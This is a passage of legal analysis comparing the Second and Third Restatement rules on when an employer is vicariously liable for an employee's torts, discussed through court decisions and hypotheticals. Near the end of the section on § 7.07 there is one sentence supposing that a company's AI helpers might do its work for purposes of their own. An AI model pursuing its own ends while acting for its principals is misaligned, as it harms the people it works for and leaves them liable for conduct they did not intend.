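The employee's purpose does not easily explain these decisions. Under comment f, the employee's reason for firing the gun is what matters, but in these decisions it stops mattering once the dispute counts as the employer's business. The decisions make more sense if employers should bear the risk that the job will lead to quarrels, but the majority in *Trump v. Carroll* expressly refused to make employers liable for every tort that is a risk of their business.

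### The delivery driver's old enemy

The majority tried to settle the timing rule in 2023. Blackburne-Rigsby held that the employee need not have a purpose to serve the employer at the precise moment of the tort. Having one in the moments before can be enough "when warranted by the factual context". She reasoned that a jury that looked only at a split second would miss a work purpose that had started the conduct and then "fell out". She also rejected the view that the jury should consider the entire course of conduct, which she attributed to the Third Restatement, because it would make employers liable too often.

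She argued from the text that § 228 refers to the employee's "conduct", which is broader than the tort. Courts do read the word broadly in accident cases. When a courier driver takes a corner too fast, the relevant conduct is delivering parcels. By analogy, the conduct in a fight over a delivery charge might be the whole attempt to collect it. But comment f deals specifically with an employee who loses his temper over something at work, and under it the employer is not liable. Blackburne-Rigsby acknowledged that the District's cases "expand somewhat" on a narrow reading of the Restatement.

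Some of the cases she cited are about how to prove an employee's purpose, which is a separate question from when he must have had it. In *Argenbright* the court wanted a jury to decide when, if ever, the guard's personal desires had taken over. In *Blair v. District of Columbia* (2018), the D.C. Court of Appeals revived a claim over an off-duty policeman who had allegedly kicked a man in the head, and it looked at what the policeman did after the assault. Evidence from ten minutes earlier can help show what an employee wanted when he struck, but that doesn't mean a purpose to serve his employer ten minutes earlier is enough.

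McLeese gives the counterexample of an employee who, while walking to a house to make a delivery, sees a person he has long hated for personal reasons and punches him in the face. The employee was making a delivery in the moments before the punch, so under the majority's rule a jury could find that he had the required purpose. The employer could then argue only that the punch was unforeseeable. Under *Weinberg* the employer would have had an easier defense, because the two men had no dispute about the job. In another respect, the majority's rule is stricter than *Weinberg* about when an employer is liable. If an employee broods for an hour over a customer's complaint and then attacks the customer, the employer could be liable under *Weinberg*, but an hour is longer than the "moments" the majority's rule allows. McLeese knew of no earlier case that supported either change.

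The closest real case to his example is *Ogilby v. Eskey*, decided in the District in 1956. Shields, a delivery man, was entering a building to make a delivery when he allegedly struck Eskey several times in the eye and on the head. Shields said that Eskey had elbowed him in the stomach and grabbed him by the neck. The court let a jury decide whether the employers were liable. But it treated the case as the same in principle as a 1939 dispute between a restaurant employee and a customer he had never met, which is very different from an attack on an old enemy.

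The majority would probably say that its rule doesn't cover McLeese's driver, because elsewhere in the opinion it requires a connection between the tort and the job that goes beyond "mere opportunity", and the driver's punch has none. That answer may well spare the employer liability, but it relies on a different condition, and the purpose condition would play no part in the result. A narrower timing rule would have avoided this problem by counting the earlier purpose only if it led the employee to confront the victim. That rule would cover a guard who stops a thief and then loses his temper, but not a driver who spots an old enemy. Blackburne-Rigsby came close to it when she wrote of an "employer-related impetus" to the employee's conduct, but she did not make such an impetus a requirement.

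### A guard and a thief

The rules on the amount and timing of purpose interact, as this example shows. A store guard sees a man pocket a watch, stops him at the door, takes him to the back office and recovers the watch. The man sneers at him, and the guard immediately beats him up out of spite, with at most a passing thought that the man will not steal from the store again. Assume the claim meets the other three conditions of § 228(1). The table gives the likely answer on whether the store is liable.

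| When the guard must have had the purpose | Any purpose is enough | "Appreciable extent" | More than insignificant |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of the blows | Yes, if the passing thought was one of his reasons | Only if "appreciable" means noticeable | Probably not |
| In the moments before | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At some point in the whole course of conduct | Yes, if the detention and the beating form one course | Same | Same |

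If the guard had no thought of the store when he hit the man, every answer in the top row becomes no and the others stay the same. How much purpose is required therefore matters here only if the court looks at the moment of the blows. If the court may look back even a minute, it finds that the guard was plainly working for the store, which easily meets any of the three standards. In a case like this, the timing rule makes much more difference than the words "too little actuated", though judges and drafters have argued more about those words.

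The lower two rows differ only if time passes. Suppose the guard lets the man go, takes his lunch break and, twenty minutes later, finds him at the bus stop outside and beats him. The guard was on his break in the moments before the beating, so the store is not liable under the majority's rule. If a court considers the whole course of conduct, the victim can argue that the beating was the end of a confrontation that began at the door. The store would reply that the guard had stopped working by then and that the beating was a separate act of his own.

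## Section 7.07: assigned work, control and the independent course of conduct

Under the Third Restatement, whether the store must pay for the beating at the bus stop depends on whether the guard was still doing his job or had started something of his own. Section 7.07(2), reprinted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), states the rule in two sentences. The first covers an employee who is doing assigned work or engaging in "a course of conduct subject to the employer's control". The second excludes an act that is part of "an independent course of conduct" if the employee did not intend that course "to serve any purpose of the employer".

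Section 7.07 brings together the subjects of thirteen sections of the 1958 edition, including §§ 228, 229, 235 and 236. The Arizona Supreme Court quoted the drafters' note listing those sections when it adopted § 7.07 in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012).

### Assigned work and the employer's control

A courier driver delivering parcels is doing assigned work. The words about control also cover conduct that nobody assigned. If the driver stops to help a colleague whose van has broken down, the company may not have told him to do it, but it could tell him to stop helping and get on with his route.

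Russell (2026) points out in *What's the Gig?* that control comes into § 7.07 twice. A court first considers control over the working relationship as a whole to decide whether the worker is an employee, and later considers control over what he was doing when he committed the tort. A courier driver is still the company's employee on his day off, but the company does not control his trip to the beach.

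An employer can be liable for a tort without having controlled it. Hardly any employer directs a driver to take a corner too fast, so employers would almost never be liable if the law required such control. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, reads the Third Restatement as requiring only an opportunity to control the employee, not actual control at the moment of the misconduct.

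*Engler* shows where that opportunity ends. Ian Gray lived in Houston and was working on a natural gas compressor in Mexico for Gulf, an energy consulting company. He stayed at a hotel across the border in Yuma, Arizona. Gulf paid for his room, meals and rental car, and counted his working day from the time he left the hotel until he returned. One evening in December 2007, he got back at about 7:30 and drove to dinner with a colleague. On the way back, he made an improper left turn and hit Aaron Engler's motorcycle.

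The court held that Gulf was not liable because it did not control where, when or whether Gray ate dinner. Paying for the trip did not give Gulf control over it. If Gray had hit someone while driving the same car back from the work site, Gulf would probably have been liable, since it paid him for that drive and treated it as part of his workday.

Engler also argued that everything Gray did in Yuma served Gulf, since a man on a long assignment has to eat. The court agreed that he had to eat but did not accept that this made dinner part of his work. The argument does expose a difficulty in the phrase "any purpose of the employer". Geistfeld cites an experiment in which making people happier raised their productivity by roughly 10 to 12 percent, and asks why anything that improves an employee's well-being doesn't then serve a purpose of the employer. On that reading, a good dinner or a good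 night's sleep would serve Gulf.

The control requirement limits such arguments only if it is a true requirement. Section 7.07(2) uses "when" where the 1958 text used "if, but only if", so it does not expressly cover an act meant to serve the employer but neither assigned nor subject to the employer's control. Suppose the courier driver, on his day off, sees someone taking parcels from a company van and tackles the wrong man. In *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (2024), the Maine Supreme Judicial Court read § 7.07 as leaving such conduct outside the scope of employment, so that an employee's wish to help the company cannot by itself make the company liable.

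The opposite case is an act that the employer could control but that serves none of its purposes. In *Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering, Inc. and the Role of Control*, Potts treats control as the main test and the lack of any purpose to serve the employer as an "escape valve" for unusual cases. He imagines a gun dealer's employee who, against company policy, fires guns for fun behind the shop and accidentally shoots a neighbor. Potts thinks the employer could be liable because it could have controlled the employee's conduct.

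That seems to give control too much weight. Firing guns for fun serves no purpose of the shop, and if it was an independent course of conduct, the exclusion applies even though the employer could have stopped it. Under comment d, an employee on the employer's premises is still outside the scope of employment when his actions are "far removed in purpose" from his assigned work. The neighbor would have a better claim if the shop had long tolerated shooting out back, because the Restatement does not treat conduct as independent if the employer permits it. The Arizona court didn't rely on control alone either, since it found both that Gulf did not control Gray's dinner and that the dinner did not serve Gulf.

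### Time, place and force

Section 7.07 drops the 1958 limits of time and place because, according to comment b, many people's work is "not so readily cabined" by them. Managers, professionals and others deal with outsiders for their employer away from its premises, and they do other things in between.

Suppose a sales manager defames a competitor in an email she sends a customer from her kitchen at eleven at night. Under the old time-and-place condition, lawyers could argue about whether the kitchen was an authorized place and eleven an authorized hour. Under § 7.07, they would argue about whether writing to customers was part of her job, which is closer to the reason anyone would sue her employer. Russell cites a 2023 survey in which about 14 percent of American employees always worked from home and millions more did so on some days.

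Time and place remain useful as evidence. In *Engler* the end of the working day mattered because Gulf's control over Gray ended with it.

Some modern jobs are hard to classify even without the limits. Russell describes a driver who carries passengers for Uber and restaurant meals for DoorDash. She picks passengers going toward popular restaurants so that she will be near her next food order when she drops them off. She is working for Uber while carrying a passenger and for DoorDash while carrying a meal. Between dropping off a passenger and picking up a meal, she is arguably serving both companies, but it is hard to say that either controls what she does. Either company might also deny that she is an employee. In *Bongiovi v. Pulla* (2024), a New York trial court accepted Uber's argument that it did not control its driver's work, and ruled for Uber on vicarious liability.

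Section 7.07 also omits the old condition that intentional force be "not unexpectable", so the same test now applies to a punch as to careless driving. This fits the rest of the new approach, under which a court deals with deliberate harm by deciding whether the employee had departed from his work. But it removes a defense, because an employer can no longer escape liability merely by showing that nobody could have expected a seemingly gentle cashier to hit a customer over a bill.

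### Why the drafters kept motive

The drafters could have removed motive as well. They acknowledge in comment b that some courts instead ask, for example, whether the tort was a generally foreseeable consequence of the business, or whether the job provided the "specific impetus" for it. The drafters observe that such tests leave a jury to decide whether the job did more than create a "happenstance opportunity" for the tort. They kept motive partly because most courts used it and partly for two reasons of principle.

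The rule rests partly on an employer's ability to prevent harm. An employer who controls how people work can reduce the number of torts they commit by training and supervising them. The Restatement (Third) of Agency does not limit liability to harm the employer could have prevented. A courier company is liable if its driver causes a crash by taking a corner badly, even if it trained the driver well. But the Restatement describes intentional misconduct that is distinct from the employee's work as "not a risk that an employer can effectively control". Such misconduct may also be no more closely connected to the job than to the rest of the employee's life. For example, a driver who assaults an old enemy on a delivery route might as easily have met him elsewhere.

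Geistfeld thinks control cannot justify the rule. An employer can fire a rogue employee, but a homeowner can also dismiss an independent contractor and is not vicariously liable for the contractor's torts. The relevant control must therefore be over how the employee carries out authorized work. In Geistfeld's view, relying on that control "begs the question" of why the employer must pay when the employee does something unauthorized.

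He objects mainly to the drafters' explanation of why liability extends as far as it does. Their explanation of why liability stops at private motives has a different weakness, because employers can also prevent some private violence by screening out violent applicants.

The drafters' other reason is that it is "neither fair nor true-to-life" to describe an employee who commits a tort solely for his own ends as the employer's representative. His intention "severs the basis" for treating the act as the employer's in his dealings with the victim. This accounts well for the case of the man with the broken nose, who was not doing business with the courier company and would have known that the driver had hit him over something that happened at school.

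The drafters' view accounts less well for victims who cannot see the employee's motive. If a store guard searches a customer as an excuse to touch her, she is, as far as she can tell, dealing with the store. The drafters' view that the guard did not represent the store is more "true-to-life" for the guard than for her.

### Departure and escalation

Much of § 7.07 depends on the phrase "independent course of conduct," which comment b describes as "a departure from, not an escalation of," the employee's work or other conduct that the employer permits or controls. Escalation is still part of doing the job, though in a worse way, while a departure means the employee has stopped doing the job and begun something else.

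Illustrations 5 to 7, which the Maine court reproduced, apply the contrast to a junior manager at a fast-food restaurant whose work includes trying to resolve customers' complaints. A customer complains about slow service, and the cashier calls the manager over. While the manager and the customer discuss the complaint, the customer swears at him loudly. The manager says he will listen no longer and slams his fist into a stack of plastic trays. The trays scatter, and one injures the customer. The owner is liable because slamming the trays was incidental to the manager's work.

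In illustration 6, the customer also accuses the manager of misbehavior unrelated to the restaurant. The owner is still liable, because a customer who brings up a private matter does not take the manager outside the scope of his employment.

In illustration 7, the customer makes the same accusation, but the manager follows him into the parking lot and assaults him, saying he cannot let the accusation go unanswered. The owner is not liable.

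The result changes in illustration 7 because the manager has stopped handling the complaint and goes after the customer over a personal grievance. The private insult cannot explain the change, because illustration 6 contains the same insult. The parking lot alone cannot explain it either, because section 7.07 has no limit of place. A manager who ran outside to give the customer a refund would still be working.

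The illustrations are an imperfect comparison. The manager seems to injure the customer with the trays by accident, but in the parking lot he attacks the customer deliberately and announces his motive. No illustration has the manager punch the customer across the counter because of the private accusation. The distinction between departure and escalation favors liability in that case, since the complaint is still in progress, but a deliberate blow struck for a declared private reason looks much like a departure. The Maine court thought intentional wrongs more likely than negligent ones to have a purpose independent of the employer's interests.

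The scattered trays also show how the role of purpose has changed. The manager hits them after saying that he is finished listening, so he can hardly be trying to resolve the complaint, but the owner is still liable. In § 7.07(2), "not intended by the employee" comes directly after "course of conduct", which suggests that the purpose of the whole course matters, not the purpose of each act. A court that finds no independent course of conduct does not have to decide what the manager hoped to achieve by hitting the trays.

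Comment b is not quite consistent with that reading, because it refers to an employee who commits "a tort" solely for his own purposes. Perhaps the two can be reconciled, because an employee who lashes out in anger usually has no further purpose, private or otherwise.

In Illustration 8, a truck driver is hauling cargo at night along an isolated road when a car behind him flashes its high beams. Enraged, he blocks the road with his truck and walks toward the car, brandishing a length of pipe. He gives up when another motorist, farther back, begins to yell at him. His employer is not liable for the threat because, according to the drafters, he began an independent course of conduct, motivated by his own interests, when he left the truck to threaten the motorist.

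The trucker never hits anyone, which shows that an employee can depart from his work without doing anything very violent. The quarrel starts while he is driving his employer's truck, as Oscar Gonzalez's quarrel with Robert Nichols did, but this does not change the result. If he had instead braked sharply to frighten the driver behind him, he would still have been taking the cargo to its destination, and a court could more easily treat the braking as an escalation of his driving.

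The restaurant manager's assigned work also differs from the trucker's because it includes dealing with angry customers. An argument with a customer begins as work and can get worse without ceasing to be work. The trucker was assigned to haul a load, which did not involve confronting other motorists. An employer whose staff must handle disputes with the public therefore probably bears more of the risk that employees will lose their tempers than one whose staff only drive.

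In *Trump v. Carroll*, Blackburne-Rigsby cited the sentence about departure and escalation when she objected that the Third Restatement's approach would make employers liable too often. The illustrations should ease that worry somewhat. As the Maine court observed of the trucker, an employee's conduct can leave the scope of employment "in a moment", and the victim can then no longer rely on the employee's earlier purpose. Judge McLeese's delivery driver, who punches an old enemy, would be outside the scope of employment under § 7.07 as soon as he went over to the man. The guard who let the thief go, ate his lunch and then beat him at the bus stop would almost certainly be outside it too. The beating in the back office is a harder case because the guard had not yet finished dealing with the theft.

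### Carelessness, disobedience and extreme conduct

Under comment c, an employee who does his assigned work carelessly, or makes some other mistake in doing it, remains within the scope of employment. If carelessness took him outside that scope, a pedestrian injured by a courier's careless driving could not recover from the courier company.

Disobedience does not take an employee outside the scope of employment either. If the courier company orders its drivers to stay under the speed limit and one of them speeds, he breaches his duty under § 8.09 to follow the principal's lawful instructions, but the company is still liable to the person he hits. Geistfeld quotes Daniel Harris's point that under the opposite rule, a corporation could order all its agents to behave lawfully and then disown every tort as unauthorized. It would be liable only for what it officially intended, unlike ordinary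 people, who would be liable for what they did.

Under comment c, as under the 1958 edition, extreme conduct is evidence that an employee departed from his work, but it is not conclusive. The "character, extreme nature, or other circumstances" of what he did may show that he was acting solely for himself. Russell recounts a Connecticut case, *Glucksman v. Walters* (1995), in which an off-duty YMCA employee brutally beat a player who had fouled him or someone else in a pickup basketball game at the YMCA. The court let the claim against the employer proceed because the employee may have been acting partly out of his duty to keep order during the game. That decision predates § 7.07, but comment c allows the same reasoning.

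The Maine court gave extreme conduct more weight, holding that an employee's wish to serve the employer is not decisive if his conduct was too extreme, and too far from the employer's interests, for anyone reasonably to have intended it to serve the employer. The difference matters when, for example, a guard honestly believes that a savage beating will protect the store from thieves. Under comment c, the savagery is a reason to doubt his account of his motive, but a jury that believes him may still find the store liable. Under the Maine court's approach, the store could win even if everyone believed him. The text of § 7.07(2) fits comment c better, because it excludes conduct "not intended by the employee" to serve the employer and does not mention what a reasonable employee would have intended.

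## Where the two editions give different answers

Some judges think replacing § 228 with § 7.07 changed very little. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court took roughly that view in *Vargas v. Riverbend* (2024), a case about a racial slur at a McDonald's in Portland.

In August 2020, Tiffany Vargas and Erika Acevedo bought iced coffee at the drive-through. Vargas, who is of African-American, Native American and Portuguese descent, asked Andrew Mosley, the worker at the last window, for a cup of ice. He told her she would have to go through the drive-through again, gave his name as "Bubba" and closed the window. A colleague brought her the ice and told her Mosley's real name. As the women left, they saw Mosley walking back to the building after taking food to another car. Vargas called out something like "Have a nice day, Andrew", and he cursed at both women and shouted a racial slur.

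They sued the restaurant's owner, Riverbend, under the Maine Human Rights Act, which prohibits race discrimination by restaurants and their employees. Riverbend did not dispute that the slur was unlawful discrimination, but denied that it was liable for it. The Act makes an employer responsible for someone "acting in the interest of" the employer but gives no test for that, so both sides turned to the Restatement. Riverbend relied on § 228 and the two women on § 7.07. The trial judge ruled for Riverbend and said the result "would be the same under either", because Mosley had no purpose of serving his employer.

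The state's highest court affirmed the ruling against the women. In its view, the result under both editions depends on how far the conduct involved assigned work and was meant to serve the employer. It based its analysis on the Third Restatement, as the women had asked, for clarity and because the legislature had meant the Act to give victims a remedy. The court added that it was not necessarily abandoning the Second Restatement, particularly for negligence and other unintentional torts.

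### The employer's policies as evidence of the employee's purpose

Much of the Maine court's evidence about Mosley's purpose came from Riverbend's behavior. Riverbend had a "zero-tolerance" policy against discrimination and trained its staff on it. It had received no earlier complaints of discrimination by Mosley, and it fired him within a week and apologized. The court reasoned that an employee who discriminates is less likely to be acting independently of his employer's interests if the employer also discriminates or tolerates discrimination. A vigorously enforced policy against discrimination tends to show that the employee could not reasonably have meant to serve the employer by discriminating.

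Some of this evidence bears on what Mosley was trying to do. If his managers had used slurs to drive away customers they didn't want, he might have thought he was helping. Training against discrimination makes that hard to believe. But Riverbend fired him after the event, so the firing is relevant to his purpose only because it suggests that the policy was real. The court also cited the women's later return to the restaurant without trouble, which has no bearing on his purpose.

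The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the rule on disobedience. A courier company is still liable when a driver speeds against instructions, however vigorously it enforces the speed limit. The difference must be that speeding gets parcels delivered sooner, while the slur did nothing for the restaurant. If so, the slur itself was the best evidence of Mosley's purpose, and the policy added little. By giving the policy so much weight, the court made vicarious liability depend partly on whether the employer had been careful, which is a question for direct liability.

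### Does § 7.07 exclude an act for lack of purpose alone?

Under § 228, lack of a purpose to serve the employer is enough to put an act outside the scope of employment. Section 7.07(2) puts assigned work within the scope. Read literally, it excludes an act only when there is both an independent course of conduct and no purpose to serve the employer.

The two editions give different answers about an employee who does assigned work for wholly private reasons. Suppose a warehouse manager's job includes answering requests for references. A former subordinate who once humiliated her at a party applies for a job elsewhere. When the new company asks for a reference, she replies that he was a thief, which she knows is false. She wants only to hurt him. He sues the warehouse for defamation.

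The warehouse wins under § 228 because the manager had no purpose to serve it. Her case is almost exactly the one in comment a to § 235, an authorized act done for private ends. The warehouse loses on a literal reading of § 7.07. Answering the request was assigned work, and she never left that work to do something else, so there was no independent course of conduct.

The editions give different answers only when an employee does the job without trying to achieve anything the job is for, which is rarer than it may sound. An employee who works only for the pay is not acting for "wholly private reasons" in this sense, because he still means to deliver the parcels, which is a purpose of his employer.

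The Arizona Supreme Court gave some support to the literal reading in *Engler*, the case of the engineering employee who hit a motorcyclist on his way back from dinner. It held that an employee acts outside the scope of employment when he is pursuing a course of his own that neither advances the employer's purposes nor falls under the employer's "control or right of control". Under this test, an employee whom the employer could control stays within the scope even if he has no purpose of serving it. But the opinion begins by holding that the employee, Ian Gray, was outside the scope because his employer did not control him, which suggests that lack of control is enough. The court did not have to decide whether it is, because it found that Gray's dinner was neither under his employer's control nor for its benefit.

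Potts treats control as the main test under § 7.07 and reads *Engler* as a real change, because a plaintiff previously had to satisfy every condition, including purpose. The practice guide *Employer-Employee Law* likewise describes § 7.07(2) as focusing "simply" on whether the employee was doing assigned work or was otherwise under the employer's control.

Geistfeld instead reads the section as a motive test and cites comment b as relying exclusively on motive. He says the scope of vicarious liability "largely reduces" to whether the employee meant, at least in part, to serve the employer. In the drafters' view, an employee acting solely for his own ends does not represent the employer. This supports Geistfeld's reading, because it covers the warehouse manager whether or not she departed from her work.

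*Vargas* also favors the view that lack of a purpose to serve is enough. The court had "no doubt" that Mosley was at work and subject to Riverbend's control when he shouted the slur, but it still ruled for Riverbend. It asked whether he had engaged in an independent course of conduct, but it treated conduct as independent when its purpose "cannot have been to serve the employer", so independence was not a separate condition. The court also used the 1958 wording, describing Mosley's independent course of conduct as one "not actuated by a purpose to serve" Riverbend.

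A judge who thinks both conditions are necessary could still accept the result in *Vargas*. Mosley's job was to hand over food, and the women had finished their business with him when he shouted the slur at them. The court compared the slur to the parking-lot assault in the drafters' illustration and called it just as extreme a departure from his assigned work. His independent course of conduct may therefore have lasted only as long as the shouting. The warehouse manager is a harder case because the letter is both the assigned work and the tort.

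The literal reading fits the wording better. If lack of purpose were always enough, the drafters would not have needed the words "independent course of conduct". But they also explained that they kept motive partly because most courts used it, which suggests they did not mean to make it irrelevant whenever an employee was doing assigned work. The question is unsettled, since the Arizona and Maine courts did not have to decide a case like the warehouse manager's. The answer would also matter to a company whose AI helpers did its work for purposes of their own.

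### Five cases under both texts

The table compares the two sections in five cases. In the first, a courier driver hits a customer during an argument over an unpaid delivery charge, almost entirely because of an insult but also, slightly, to get the money. The second is the warehouse manager's letter. In the third, a sales manager working from her kitchen at eleven at night defames a competitor in an email to a customer. In the fourth, a cashier with no history of violence loses his temper in a dispute over a bill and hits the customer across the counter. In the fifth, the courier driver gets out of his van to punch an old enemy.

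| Case | § 228 (1958) | § 7.07 (2006) | What shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight purpose: the unpaid charge | Unclear: he acted "in part" for the company but perhaps "too little" | Probably inside, since any purpose prevents the exclusion | Outcome, in a court that enforces "too little actuated" |
| Assigned work for private ends: the reference | Outside | Inside if the exclusion has two conditions; outside if lack of purpose is enough | Outcome, depending on the reading |
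| Remote work at night: the email | Probably inside, but the victim must show that the time and place were authorized | Inside if writing to customers was her job | The victim has one thing fewer to prove |
| Escalation: the cashier's blow | Inside only if he still meant to serve the store and it could have expected force | Probably inside if the blow was part of handling the dispute | Outcome may change; the store loses a defense |
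| Plain departure: the old enemy | Outside | Outside | Nothing |

The burden of proof may shift too. Under § 228, the victim must prove every condition. Section 7.07 does not specify who must prove that a course of conduct was independent. Because it states a general rule and then an exclusion, a victim can argue that she need only prove that the employee was doing assigned work, and that the employer must then prove that he had departed from it. The Maine court does not seem to have read it that way. The court counted in Riverbend's favor that there was "no evidence" of Riverbend tolerating discrimination, which makes more sense if the women had to produce that evidence.

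Potts gives another example in which the limits of time and place make a difference. A gun dealer takes a gun home in the trunk of his car to show to a possible buyer. He drives over a speed bump too fast, and the gun goes off and hits a pedestrian. The dealer was trying to make a sale, so he meets the purpose test. Potts thinks the dealer's employer might escape liability under § 228, because the dealer was on his way home, but might be liable under § 7.07. That seems right if showing guns to customers at home was part of his job. It is more doubtful if Potts means that general company policies give the employer enough control, because the court in *Engler* looked for control at the moment of the accident.

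In all four cases in the table where something changes, the newer text is at least as good for the victim. Two Arizona cases show that it can also be worse. In *McCloud v. Kimbro* (2010), an Arizona appeals court applied conditions like those of § 228 to a state employee who was driving to a restaurant during an out-of-town assignment. It held that he was within the scope of his employment because the trip was the kind of work he was employed to do, he was within the time and place limits of a temporary assignment, and he was partly serving his employer, since people on long assignments have to eat. The Arizona Supreme Court rejected that reasoning when it adopted § 7.07 in *Engler*.

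The change of edition doesn't fully explain the different results. *McCloud* involved a state regulation that placed such trips within the scope of employment. A different panel of the same appeals court had already ruled against Aaron Engler, partly because Gray was outside the authorized limits of time and place. The result can depend as much on how generously a judge reads the old conditions as on which edition the judge uses.

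### Which states follow which edition

Arizona is the clearest example of a state that has adopted § 7.07. Its courts had used § 228 but disagreed about how the employer's control fitted into it. Potts found decisions that treated control as a separate requirement, as part of the first condition, or as background, and a 2008 decision that called it "arguably" a fourth factor. In 2012 the state supreme court took up *Engler* to resolve the conflict with *McCloud*. It thought § 7.07 was consistent with the control test Arizona already used. It also refused to borrow the broader rules of workers' compensation, under which employees recover for their own injuries at work without proving fault, because vicarious liability exposes employers to claims from an indefinite number of strangers.

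Maine is harder to classify. In 2000 the First Circuit found that the state followed § 228. Maine's highest court cited the Second Restatement in 2003 and 2009, both editions in 2011, and the Third in 2012 and 2017. After *Vargas*, the Third governs claims that an employee discriminated against a customer, but a Maine lawyer with a road accident case would be wise to argue under both.

The District of Columbia reaffirmed § 228 in 2023, in *Trump v. Carroll*. Utah uses conditions much like those of § 228. Geistfeld describes *Burton v. Chen* (2023), in which a patient with chronic pain alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication. The Utah Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her claim against his employer because such acts were not of the general kind he was employed to perform, so it did not need to consider his motive.

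Delaware has kept the purpose condition but interpreted it broadly. McLoud (2026), in *An Extension of the Law of Torts or Not?*, discusses *Doe v. State* (2013), in which a police officer allegedly sexually assaulted a shoplifting suspect while driving her to court. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim against the state proceed. It found that the officer was doing the kind of work he was employed to do, within authorized limits of time and place, and that courts had read the phrase "in part to serve his employer" broadly. A court applying the literal reading of § 7.07 could reach the same result without supposing that the officer was trying to serve the state, if it treated the assault as part of the assigned drive.

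Some states follow neither edition. Some California courts ask whether the act was required by or incidental to the employee's duties, or whether the employer could reasonably have foreseen it, according to Justia's copy of the state's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment*. Louisiana courts often apply their own four-factor test. Courts in Minnesota have held employers liable without requiring a purpose to serve, as have courts in Indiana, at least for police officers.

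New York also uses its own wording rather than that of either Restatement. *Employment law* (2026), a post on a New York civil practice blog, summarizes the rule that a state appeals court applied in *Doe v. Yeshiva of Brooklyn*, decided on 25 March 2026. The employer may be liable for negligent or intentional torts that are generally foreseeable and a natural incident of the job, but not for assaults that do not further its business. The rule combines foreseeability with something like a purpose test.

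Counting states by the edition their courts cite therefore gives only a rough idea of their law. Geistfeld finds that the vast majority of courts have kept the motive test, and a court can keep it while citing § 228, § 7.07 or its own precedents.

### The Institute's newer rule

The American Law Institute has since restated the rule in the vicarious liability chapter of a Restatement of Torts volume begun in 2019. McLoud quotes § 5 from a 2023 draft, under which an employee acts within the scope of employment only when two conditions are met. He must be doing assigned work or be subject to the employer's control, and he must intend his conduct "in any way to serve any purpose of the employer".

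This wording would settle the two hardest cases in the table. The warehouse would not be liable for its manager's letter, because she did not mean to serve it. The courier company could be liable for its driver's blow, because "in any way" covers even a faint wish to collect the money. Under the draft, an employee also does not leave the scope of employment merely by becoming angry or losing self-control. This supports the claim of the customer whom the cashier hit, if the cashier still meant to serve the store.

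The American Law Institute's members did not vote on that chapter in 2023 because they ran out of time after a debate about medical monitoring, according to the Institute's project page, *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. In May 2025 they approved a later draft, subject to amendments. That draft still has a § 5 on scope of employment, though its wording may differ from the 2023 version. Lawyers may cite the approved draft as the Institute's position until the official text appears.

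The same draft's special rule on sexual assault, § 11, is further evidence of how the Institute understands the ordinary rule. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *American Law Institute Endorses Novel Vicarious Liability Tort for Employee Sexual Assaults* (2025), an alert from a law firm that defends companies, reproduces the text. Under § 11, an employer may be liable for an assault on a particularly vulnerable person if, among other conditions, the employee was doing assigned work or was subject to the employer's control. The employee needs no purpose of serving the employer, and the Institute acknowledges that this "breaks with traditional tort doctrine". Dropping the purpose requirement would be a break only if the ordinary rule requires that purpose even when the employee is doing assigned work.

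The Institute now seems to regard lack of purpose as enough to exclude an act. The man whom the warehouse manager defamed could still argue for the literal reading in Arizona, because the state supreme court adopted § 7.07 and has never ruled on a case like his.

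## Employees who act for themselves: the critics and the other routes to the employer

If an act falls outside the scope of employment whenever the employee has no purpose to serve the employer, an employer will seldom have to pay someone whom an employee sexually assaults at work. Most employees who commit such assaults are plainly serving only themselves, although a guard who gropes a suspected shoplifter may also be looking for stolen goods, as the D.C. Court of Appeals recognized in *Argenbright*. In *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998), which Geistfeld quotes, the U.S. Supreme Court called it the "general rule" that sexual harassment is not within the scope of employment.

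Critics of the purpose test often cite the Utah Supreme Court's *Burton v. Chen* (2023). Julie Burton, the chronic-pain patient mentioned earlier, had monthly appointments for several years at the Alta Pain Physicians clinic. She testified that the physician assistant, Oscar Johnson, touched her sexually, threatened to withhold her medication, and threatened to kill people she loved. Several other patients reported similar abuse. Johnson later admitted to the state licensing authority to "inappropriate sexual behavior" with patients. Burton settled with him and pursued her claims against the clinic and his supervising doctor.

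The trial judge rejected her vicarious claims because Johnson was not doing the kind of work he was hired to do and because nothing suggested that he was trying to serve his employer. The Utah Supreme Court affirmed on the first ground and did not consider the second. *Burton* is therefore an awkward example for critics of the purpose condition, because she would have lost even if Utah had abolished it. Geistfeld avoids this difficulty by using "motive test" to name the whole inquiry, including whether the employee was doing the kind of work he was hired to do.

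Whether an assault is the kind of act an employee was hired to do depends on how a court describes it. Burton described Johnson's conduct as pain relief, because he had reportedly told her and another patient that he could make their pain "go away". The court described it as sexual abuse, relying on a 1992 decision about a police officer who molested a child and told him it was a police relaxation technique. The court added that the clinic had hired Johnson on the understanding that he would not behave improperly with patients. That is a weak reason, because a courier company also hires drivers on the understanding that they won't run people over, and it can still be liable when they do.

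The court had to distinguish its own decision in *M.J. v. Wisan* (2016), which held that a jury could find a trustee's sexual misconduct within the scope of his role. The trustee was Warren Jeffs, leader of a polygamous church, and the trust existed to further the church's doctrines, including the marriage of underage girls. A victim in Utah can therefore meet the purpose-to-serve test in the rare case where the organization wanted the abuse.

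### Objections to the purpose test

Complaints that agency law makes employers' liability too narrow go back at least to Harold Laski's *The Basis of Vicarious Liability* (1916), which Geistfeld cites. Martha Chamallas, in *Vicarious Liability in Torts* (2013), argues that the law has a "sex exception". She says courts treat sexual abuse by employees as unusual when it is common, and she compares this to the special obstacles that rape prosecutions faced in criminal courts before the 1970s.

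The purpose test, as written, makes no exception for sexual assault. The man whose nose the courier driver broke loses for the same reason as a victim of sexual assault, which is that the employee did not act to serve the employer. Chamallas has a stronger case against courts that interpret the rules loosely to hold employers liable for other violence but not for sexual assault, and some of those courts have abandoned the purpose test. She finds that states that reject the test, such as California, do not consistently rule for victims of sexual abuse either.

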